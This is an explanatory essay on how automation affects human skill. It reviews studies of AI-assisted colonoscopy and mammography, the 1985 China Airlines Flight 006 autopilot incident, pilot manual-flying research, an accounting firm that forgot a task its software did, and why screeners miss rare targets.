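On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, not the screening ones that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing.

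The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which would raise it. Adjusting for both hardly changed the result. But Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for what was in the records, and more than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the examination. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the date alone determined which later patients had a colonoscopy without AI.

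Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. But it would normally raise the rates at the weaker centres, and those fell slightly. A comparison with centres that never had the software would have been more informative. If their rates had also dropped that winter, the season or the change in patients would be a better explanation than AI.

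In the same three months, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients. This is also below the original 28.4 percent, though chance could explain the difference. An earlier trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, so if doctors had kept their old skill when using it, their rate should have been about 34 percent. Whatever lowered the rate therefore seems to have affected colonoscopies both with and without AI. The cause could be different patients, hurried examinations, or doctors who had begun to search less carefully whether or not they were using AI.

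Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the trials that found the software useful will have exaggerated its benefit wherever the same doctors worked both ways. In Poland, detection with the software was about three percentage points higher than unaided detection in the same months, but no better than detection before the software arrived. Zhou replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking, in each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI.

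### Lost skill or less searching

The Polish doctors had little time to forget their skills. The study includes an average of only about 39 colonoscopies with AI per doctor, though this leaves out the first procedures at each centre. Each doctor also did about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, compared with 42 in the earlier one. Someone with decades of experience seems very unlikely to stop recognising adenomas under those conditions. Osmani suggested that the doctors might instead have changed their habits.

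In an experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter in the same journal, interpret this as a sign that doctors wait for boxes instead of searching for polyps. That habit could persist when the software is off. The Polish study did not track eye movements, so this is a guess about what happened there.

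A doctor with a habit of waiting for the software could still recognise a polyp but would search less thoroughly for a while after the software was turned off. This habit would fall somewhere between lost skill and the complacency that Macnamara and colleagues describe, and it might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

In another letter, with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that a shift of attention need not be harmful, because doctors who leave some of the spotting to software could put more effort into exposing the whole lining, including areas behind folds. They recommended that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular work with the software off. But the Polish doctors already worked without it on many days, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, this practice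 was not enough to prevent it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they did the study to generate hypotheses, and they compared the result to the loss of manual flying skill among pilots who rely on automation.

### Thirteen doctors in Norway

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having already done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues expected both groups to find more polyps with AI and to keep the improvement afterwards.

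They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The last column compares the final phase with the first.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

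The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but there is little sign that they kept the improvement afterwards. The group's average was higher in the final phase than at the start, at 36.3 percent. However, three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase, so the average depended mostly on the other four, who had found more polyps from the beginning. If every doctor had repeated their original rate, this change in who did the work would still have raised the average to 35.8 percent. The odds ratio, which accounts for differences between doctors, shows practically no change.

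This result doesn't rule out deskilling among the inexperienced doctors. Their final phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and doctors that early in their careers might be expected to improve with practice over that time. A loss of skill caused by AI could have cancelled out the improvement. A comparison group of similar doctors who never used the software would have helped to test this.

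The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and a few complained about its warning sound. Doctors who pay little attention to the AI's boxes are unlikely to become dependent on them, so the trial may not be a strong test of what happens to experts who rely on AI. Experts benefited more in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of the same system. Their detection rate was 59.9 percent with AI and 47.3 percent without it, while less experienced doctors did not improve significantly.

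### How far the two studies disagree

For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway. The Norwegian interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. The lower end of the Norwegian interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. The difference between the two odds ratios could be due to chance (p of about 0.07 by a rough calculation). The Norwegian trial therefore does not confirm that AI makes experienced doctors worse, but it is compatible with a smaller effect than the one in Poland.

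The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also not adjusted for changes in their patients. In the final phase, 8 percent of patients came for follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, down from 11 percent in the first. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, so this change alone would have lowered the detection rate a little.

The Polish study counted adenomas of any size that a laboratory had confirmed, while the Norwegian study counted adenomas and other types of polyp, but only those the doctor judged to be at least 5 millimetres across. The software mostly helps doctors find small adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial from 2026, found that the extra adenomas were mainly tiny ones. If doctors had become worse at spotting the smallest adenomas, the Polish measure could show it,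 but the Norwegian measure would largely miss it.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their experienced doctors' final, unaided phase came on average about four months after the phase with AI, and a brief dip at the start would hardly affect the average for the whole phase. Comparing each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies in that phase with the later ones might reveal such a dip, but measuring it reliably would require many more doctors.

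Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, told Scientific American in June 2026 that researchers needed more studies to confirm deskilling.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

A hospital in Yokohama installed detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. Kudo, Ide and colleagues tracked the doctors' results from 2021 to 2023 in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, using 4,712 matched patients. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent continued to do well without AI, and those who started lower showed no significant change.

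Here, too, doctors kept moving between aided and unaided work, but for much longer than in the Polish study. Over the three years, they could also have improved for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The Japanese study is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it can't show whether doctors would have done even better without the software.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that in the same data, doctors had found more cancers and more high-grade adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, in the patients examined without AI. Henry and East suggested that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the software could make doctors worse at finding dangerous growths even while it is on.

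The figures in *Reply to Henry and East* make this less convincing. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8 percent without AI and 0.7 percent with it, and high-grade adenoma rates of 4.6 and 3.0 percent. If each group had 2,356 patients, these percentages do not match the case counts the reply also gives. The 79 high-grade adenomas found without AI would be 3.4 percent, close to the 3.1 percent found with it. The number of cancers would still differ, with 31 found without AI and 16 with it. The reply attributes this to differences between the patients, since the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across and doctors should not need software to notice growths that size. That is plausible, but a distracted doctor can also miss a large growth.

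### Doctors who trained with the software

Orzeszko and colleagues studied six doctors in Poland who had recently finished their training. Three had trained with the same software that Budzyń and colleagues studied, and three without it. All had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI.

The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss (12.5 versus 7.1 percent). If the software had kept them from learning to search, they would probably have found fewer of both.

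Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. Even false alarms may have helped, since trainees had to look closely at each suspicious spot and decide whether it was a polyp. The AI-trained doctors later took about nine minutes to inspect the bowel, compared with eight for the others, although these times were missing for 38 percent of patients. Beginners also have more to gain from a box than experts do, because it can show them kinds of polyp they don't yet recognise.

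However, the evidence comes from only six doctors. The published interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, was calculated as if each of the 6,000 patients provided independent evidence about the training. But some doctors are much better than others at finding adenomas. In an earlier study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. With only three people in each group, one or two talented doctors could produce a five-point gap. The doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, their mentors differed, and there was no record of their performance during training.

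The Norwegian doctors gained no lasting benefit from AI, but they had already done at least 100 colonoscopies without it and then used it for only about 100 more. Trainees may learn more from the software if they use it from the start, with a supervisor who can explain why a box it draws is right or wrong. A trial that randomly assigned new trainees to learn with or without the software could test this.

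### Reading mammograms

Checking mammograms for breast cancer is a similar task. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people found fewer cancers when they expected help from AI. The expectation alone seems to have made them search less well, which again suggests a change in effort more than a loss of ability.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnoses up to August 2026. Of the nine studies that provide most of its evidence, only the Polish colonoscopy study tested whether doctors got worse at working unaided. Others showed that doctors using AI did much worse when its suggestions were wrong or when it missed a cancer. Because these doctors still had AI help, the results are evidence of misplaced trust and not necessarily of lost skill.

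The largest trial in Sánchez's review compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists, among 105,934 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and had 44 percent less reading to do. These are strong results for assisted performance, but the trial did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI afterwards, when they would have had less recent practice.

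## Autopilots that compensate for faults

Budzyń and colleagues compared the doctors in their study to airline pilots, who have worked with automation for much longer. An autopilot moves the same controls the pilots use, and on a long flight it may do nearly all the steering. It may compensate for a fault so well that the pilots don't see how serious the problem is until the autopilot can do no more, as in an accident over the Pacific in 1985. The pilots may also have lost some of the skills they need to take over, a risk that a later simulator study examined.

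### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet. The autopilot could turn the control wheel, which moves panels on the wings and tips the aircraft left or right. It could not use the rudder, the panel on the tail that swings the nose sideways and is the main remedy for uneven thrust. In the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US National Transportation Safety Board used the flight recorder to reconstruct what happened:

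1. Turbulence raised the aircraft's speed, so the automatic throttle reduced power on all four engines. When the speed fell again, it called for more power.
2. Three engines responded. The fourth, the outermost on the right, stayed at low power, probably because its fuel control was worn and it was supplying most of the cabin's air.
3. The extra thrust on the left pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot turned the wheel left to keep the wings level.
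4. About 90 seconds later, the fourth engine went out completely. The aircraft slowed down, and the autopilot turned the wheel further.
5. A minute after that, the wheel reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply. The aircraft began to roll right.
6. The captain, who was trying to stop the loss of speed, disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster. Within four seconds the wheel returned to the centre, which removed the correction. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud.

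The aircraft fell more than 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after it came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. The dive tore large pieces off the tail, but only two people were seriously injured.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left |
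| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, autopilot disconnected | 64° right |

In the minute after the engine went out, the autopilot used up its remaining control, yet the bank hardly changed. The autopilot can apply at most 22.9 degrees of wheel, so it keeps the wings level if balancing the engines takes 20 degrees, but the aircraft rolls if it takes 25. A pilot who looks only at the bank therefore can't tell an easy correction from one that is about to fail. The stepping robot that cancelled errors in people's leg movements had a similar effect.

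The crew knew that the engine had failed, but not how close the autopilot was to its limit. The moving wheel was the best clue, but pilots don't normally check it while the autopilot is flying.

The autopilot explains only part of the accident, because the instruments showed the growing bank for the last 50 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The attitude indicator, which shows the bank, was right beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching.

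### The crew's mistakes and fatigue

According to the training manual, a pilot who loses an engine should use the rudder to balance the thrust, disconnect the autopilot, adjust the controls and then reconnect the autopilot. The captain left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine first failed to respond, and used no rudder before losing control. He also ordered the flight engineer to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, although restarts work only below about 30,000 feet. Closing an air valve might have helped the engine recover, but the flight engineer had earlier forgotten to do it.

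The first officer warned the captain about the falling speed and later about the bank. But the captain had not asked him to fly the aircraft or help with the engine. In the cloud, both pilots believed their attitude indicators had broken. The NTSB found no sign of a fault and concluded the pilots were disoriented. Ten seconds after the captain took over, the control wheel was turned 59 degrees to the right, the direction in which the aircraft was already rolling.

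The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

The crew may also have been tired. It was 2:14 a.m. in Taiwan, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and the flight had lasted nearly ten hours. The captain had rested for five hours on board but slept for only two. The NTSB rejected fatigue as an explanation because the captain had seemed alert to the problem as it developed, and the first officer had done his job well with less rest. The commentary *Case Study China Airlines 006*, from Code7700, disputes this, arguing that it is hard to believe two experienced pilots would otherwise have failed so completely. The NTSB's reasoning doesn't rule fatigue out, because a tired captain could well be alert to one problem and miss another.

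There is less reason to think that the captain had forgotten how to handle an engine failure. He had flown 747s for 3,748 hours, had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, and had passed both of his checks the year before. But China Airlines did not teach pilots to recover from an extreme dive, and the main US airlines had similar training programmes. Neither pilot had flown aerobatics since training in the air force.

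### Why people take over when they are least prepared

Two years before the accident, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this kind of failure could happen. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by working against its effects, so that nobody sees a trend until it is out of control.

Her larger argument begins with the engineers who design such systems. They automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever they can't work out how to automate. This often includes taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that operators need three things to do this well, and automation weakens all of them:

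- **Skill with the controls.** Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the timing and size of each adjustment. An operator who is out of practice may correct too much in one direction and then the other. It is then hard to tell whether the system is behaving oddly because of the fault or because of the operator's own clumsy control.
- **Knowledge of how the system behaves.** People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often.
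- **A picture of what is happening now.** Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

An emergency also tends to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills.

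Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes and "fail obviously". She also recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate.

Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies, some of which found benefits from automation. Johannsen and Rouse, for example, found that pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it left them free to think. The autopilot also gave the captain of Flight 006 time to think, but he used that time to watch the airspeed.

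### Norman's case for better feedback

Donald Norman, a psychologist then at the University of California, San Diego, drew a different lesson from Flight 006. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argued that the trouble was the poor feedback automation gives people, not the amount of automation.

Norman imagined a captain who hands the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is not flying in either case. The autopilot kept turning the wheel further without reporting it, but a first officer doing the same would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

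A fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987 supports this. The flight engineer noticed that one tank was losing fuel that the engines should not have been using and told the captain, who then looked and saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been compensating for the uneven weight of the wings without anyone noticing. Norman later took part in an informal simulator re-creation of the leak, in which an officer who had read the incident report still missed the position of the wheel.

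Norman's third case was the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod. The captain, possibly already dead from a heart attack, didn't respond when the first officer said they were too low. This captain rarely answered, so the silence seemed normal. Norman used the crash to show that poor communication can be dangerous even without automation. The crash also weakens the thought experiment, since it shows that human colleagues don't always keep each other informed.

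Norman wanted automation to keep pilots informed as a good colleague would, with frequent, unobtrusive comments. More alarms would not achieve this, because pilots already had too many alarms, which were often unreliable. Designers tend to neglect feedback because the equipment works without it, and the need for it becomes obvious only when something fails.

An alert for one particular fault would be easy to build. If the autopilot on Flight 006 had alerted the crew when the wheel passed 15 degrees, about two thirds of its limit, the alert would have come at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, judging by the recorder data. Norman's harder problem was designing a system that would also recognise other faults. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this, or how to tell pilots about a fault without irritating them.

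### What each remedy would fix

Bainbridge and Norman agreed that automation should reveal when it is working unusually hard. Norman also accepted that relying on automation may have weakened pilots' manual skills. Pilots need both feedback and practice. A pilot who learns that the autopilot is near its limit still has to know what to do, and one who flies well by hand may still miss a fault that the autopilot is masking.

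Disconnecting the autopilot as soon as the engine faltered, as the NTSB suggested, might have helped the captain notice the hidden fault. The captain would have had to hold the wheel and would probably have felt the growing pull. But flying by hand would also have left less attention for the engine.

Some crews keep relying on automation even when its mistakes are visible. The NTSB described two earlier accidents in which aircraft ran off the end of the runway after landing too fast. In both, the crews kept using the automatic throttle although it was holding a speed well above the one they had set. Complacency seems to explain those accidents better than a lack of feedback or skill.

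### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots first followed a programmed route with the autopilot on. They also flew by hand, sometimes with a display that computed which way to steer and sometimes with only the basic instruments. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went well off course. The table shows how many errors the pilots made in 48 assignments of each kind as they approached the airport area.

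| Error | Autopilot | By hand, with steering display | By hand, basic instruments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The pilots made more errors when flying by hand, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand skills were rusty but mostly intact. A study of 16 pilots could easily miss a real decline, though. The pilots also had more trouble in a missed approach, when a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering display off.

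The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
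| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after breaking off the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot finished without any significant navigation error. The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment, but often lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this was "flat-out intellectual work".

Casner and colleagues then switched off the system that normally warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, 5 of the 16 did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all 5 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed down enough to trigger the stall warning, which means the wings are close to losing lift. Half the pilots triggered it at least four times,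 and one triggered it 13 times.

Unlike the crew of Flight 006 in the first minute after the engine went out, these pilots noticed the symptom, but they often failed to work out the cause or act on it. An alert that only signaled a problem would have added little.

### Did the pilots lose these skills?

Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they could not measure whether the pilots' skills had declined. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Pilots who said they practised this in their regular training did no better than the rest, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

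Better evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. People learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and then took another test. They kept most of their manual skills, but their thinking skills, including memory for procedures, declined considerably. Airline pilots who use automation still fly, so they have a chance to keep these thinking skills fresh by following what the computer does.

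Some pilots may stop following the flight when a computer handles the navigation. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5 percent when they navigated without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Pilots may lose thinking skills when they stop following the flight, but the study measured mind-wandering and performance in the same session, so it may be that pilots who concentrate poorly do worse at everything.

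A recent review adds little evidence on how fast these skills fade. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, modelled the loss with the formula

skill after t months = starting skill × e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of forgetting. To set this rate for thinking skills, Leonidov cited Casner and colleagues for a decline of about 30 percent in four months. By the formula, a pilot's skill would fall to 80 percent, Leonidov's minimum, after about two and a half months. But Casner and colleagues measured no such decline. The four months seem to come from the 1971 experiment, and the 30 percent from the share of the variation in navigation errors that went with mind-wandering.

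### What the accident records can show

Leonidov also collected 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which crews of commercial jets lost control in flight. The safety reports behind this count covered about 450 million flight hours, or roughly six million hours per case. Such cases are often deadly. Leonidov cites figures from the airline association IATA showing that 30 loss-of-control accidents killed 949 people between 2012 and 2016.

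In 41 of the 73 cases, investigators cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's condition or wrong control inputs. Lost skill didn't necessarily contribute to all 41 accidents, because late recognition may result from a hidden fault, and a pilot can make a wrong input because they never learned the right one.

Air France Flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings and the autopilot disconnected. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as a case of automation eroding skills. But the passage it quotes from the accident report attributes the crash to the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude. That is a failure to build a skill, and more practice at low altitude might not have corrected it.

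Automation has probably prevented far more accidents than it has caused. Norman noted in 1989 that accident rates had fallen as automation spread, although other improvements may also have contributed. Accident reports rarely show this benefit, because a fault that an autopilot handles safely seldom leads to an investigation. The engine that lost power on Flight 006 had also done so on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued safely. But both crews had been reducing thrust to idle, so the thrust was probably much less uneven than on Flight 006.

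### Advice on flying by hand

Regulators now encourage airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises that every pilot should be fully capable of manual flying, and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise it on ordinary flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency updated its own advice in June 2025 in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). Neither document is binding, and Leonidov adds that current rules don't require practice in manual flying between annual checks. Since 2019, however, pilots have had to train in recovering from extreme pitch or bank angles, which the crew of Flight 006 had not done at their airline.

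Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, an article on an industry presentation, describes the American advice as favouring more freedom for pilots to fly by hand and the European advice as more cautious, with a risk assessment first. It also quotes an observation, based on impression rather than measurement, that more pilots now make an aircraft swing back and forth with their own corrections, as Bainbridge predicted for operators who are out of practice.

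Casner's pilots made more speed and altitude errors by hand than with the autopilot, which is a reason for caution. Swan Fly's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a training organisation's summary of the European bulletin, advises airlines to consider workload, weather and airspace complexity. Flying by hand on a quiet, clear day is safer, but it gives pilots little practice at diagnosing a failure. Casner and colleagues suggested practising such thinking skills more often, in flight or in regular training, and noted evidence that simulators on an ordinary computer can be effective.

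## Checking automated work in accounting and airport screening

Office workers can lose the knowledge behind a task and not notice for years, even when their job includes checking the software that does it. This happened to accountants at a firm in Northern Europe. Pilots who can't fly by hand, by contrast, find out soon after the autopilot disconnects. Airport screeners seldom learn whether they would catch a weapon, because weapons almost never appear. Evidence from accounting and airport screening helps test the claim that people with less skill are worse at oversight.

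### An accounting firm that forgot a task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an international firm with nearly 1,000 employees that kept accounts for other companies. One of its tasks was tracking the falling value of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. This is difficult because the firm's country has one set of rules for company accounts and another for tax.

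Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, at €10,000 a year, while the tax rules let it deduct 25 percent of the remaining value each year. In the first year the tax deduction is €25,000, so the accountant has to record a difference of €15,000. In the second year the deduction is €18,750, and the total difference grows to €23,750. If nobody records these differences, the accounts and the tax forms stop matching, and the cause can be hard to trace years later.

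In 2008 the firm bought software that did this work. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a method of depreciation. The software calculated the rest and produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form. The software's maker updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports.

In 2015 the firm's managers decided to move everything to a single accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't add up. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old software had always done it. One accountant, whom the study calls Amy, said "we kind of didn't even know" that it did. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to find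 and correct the errors.

The accountants had lost the ability to do the task and had sent out faulty work without noticing. The fault was an omission, which is especially hard to spot for someone who doesn't know anything should be there.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a set of loops:

1. The task is a burden. People can reduce the burden by learning to do it well, which takes years, or by giving it to software, which helps at once.
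2. The software works, so people come to trust it and pay less attention.
3. As they pay less attention, they forget what they knew and don't learn about new rules.
4. Doing the task by hand would now be harder than before, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.
5. Managers see faster work and no complaints, so they don't insist on training, and attention falls further.

The accountants stopped keeping up with tax law, checking reports before they sent them, and following what the software was doing. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, said "there was no danger" because the software worked.

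The software had also removed a source of feedback. Before 2008 the tax office often wrote to the accountants about mistakes and unclear entries. Afterwards it hardly wrote at all, because the reports were right. When it did ask a question, the software suggested an answer, and an accountant called Mary remembered pasting it into the reply without much thought.

As a precaution, the firm chose one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but it only encouraged the others to attend courses and never tested their knowledge. The expert disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining knowledge with them.

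The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. This is a problem for Norman's argument that automation mainly needs to give people better feedback. However, Norman wanted an autopilot that would provide comments unprompted, whereas the accountants had to look for explanations of results that seemed fine.

The accountants slowly regained the skill. They studied the old software's manual and worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it had reached its figures. The firm ran workshops and made training compulsory. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the decision to replace the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Complacency presumably ended as soon as the tax office's questions arrived, so they spent most of that time relearning the skill or learning it for the first time.

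### What one firm can show

The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm. Only four of them had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the years with the software, so the account depends on what people remembered. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) seems to describe the same firm, so it probably does not add a second case.

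Some of what the study calls erosion was probably a failure to learn. Amy and Mary joined around the time the department adopted the software. They knew the standard cases but, unlike Sue, had never mastered the difficult ones. Because the software handled those, they had little reason to learn them.

The accountants also had a motive to stress how much they had lost, because they were asking the managers to add automatic functions to the new system. The change increased their workload too, which could have caused mistakes even among people who knew what to do. Amy's remark is the best evidence against the workload explanation, because a busy accountant who knew about the depreciation differences would probably have mentioned them to someone.

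The study's main limitation as evidence about oversight is that the software apparently made no mistakes in the seven years that the accountants approved its reports without checking them. The study therefore can't show how many software errors a skilled accountant would have caught that an unskilled one would have missed. It does show that people can be formally responsible for checking a system without being able to do so, and that they and their managers may not realise this.

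Earlier research on auditors suggests the firm was not unusual. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which heavy use of decision software was associated with weaker knowledge, even among very experienced auditors. People tend to rely heavily on such software when the task is complex, they know the software well, and it fits the way they think. All three conditions applied to the firm's accounting software.

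### Why people miss rare things

Even people skilled enough to catch an error may miss it if errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools among other objects in a laboratory version of baggage screening. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, about 16 percent when one image in ten did, and about 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of cancer screening, notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

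Many real searches involve even rarer targets. The same study gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 115 cases per 100,000, or roughly one in 870. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about baggage screening, and found that players were very bad at detecting the rarest items. Players of a free game have less reason to be careful than security officers, but officers have to keep searching for much longer.

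*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. The baggage screening figure comes from undercover tests at US airports. Those tests also covered other parts of the checkpoint, such as hand searches, so the figure doesn't measure how often people miss weapons on an X-ray screen.

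People may miss a rare target because they give up the search sooner, don't look in the right places, or see the target but mistake it for something else. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people usually give fewer false alarms as well when targets are rare, which suggests that they become less willing to say yes. Sometimes they press the "no" button too quickly out of habit, and they may not be paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people, compared searches where the target was present 10 percent of the time with searches where it was present 50 percent of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. Casner's airline pilots also thought about other things more often when the flight computer was navigating.

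None of these explanations involves a loss of skill. A person who misses a tool in the hundredth bag would probably find it if half the bags contained one.

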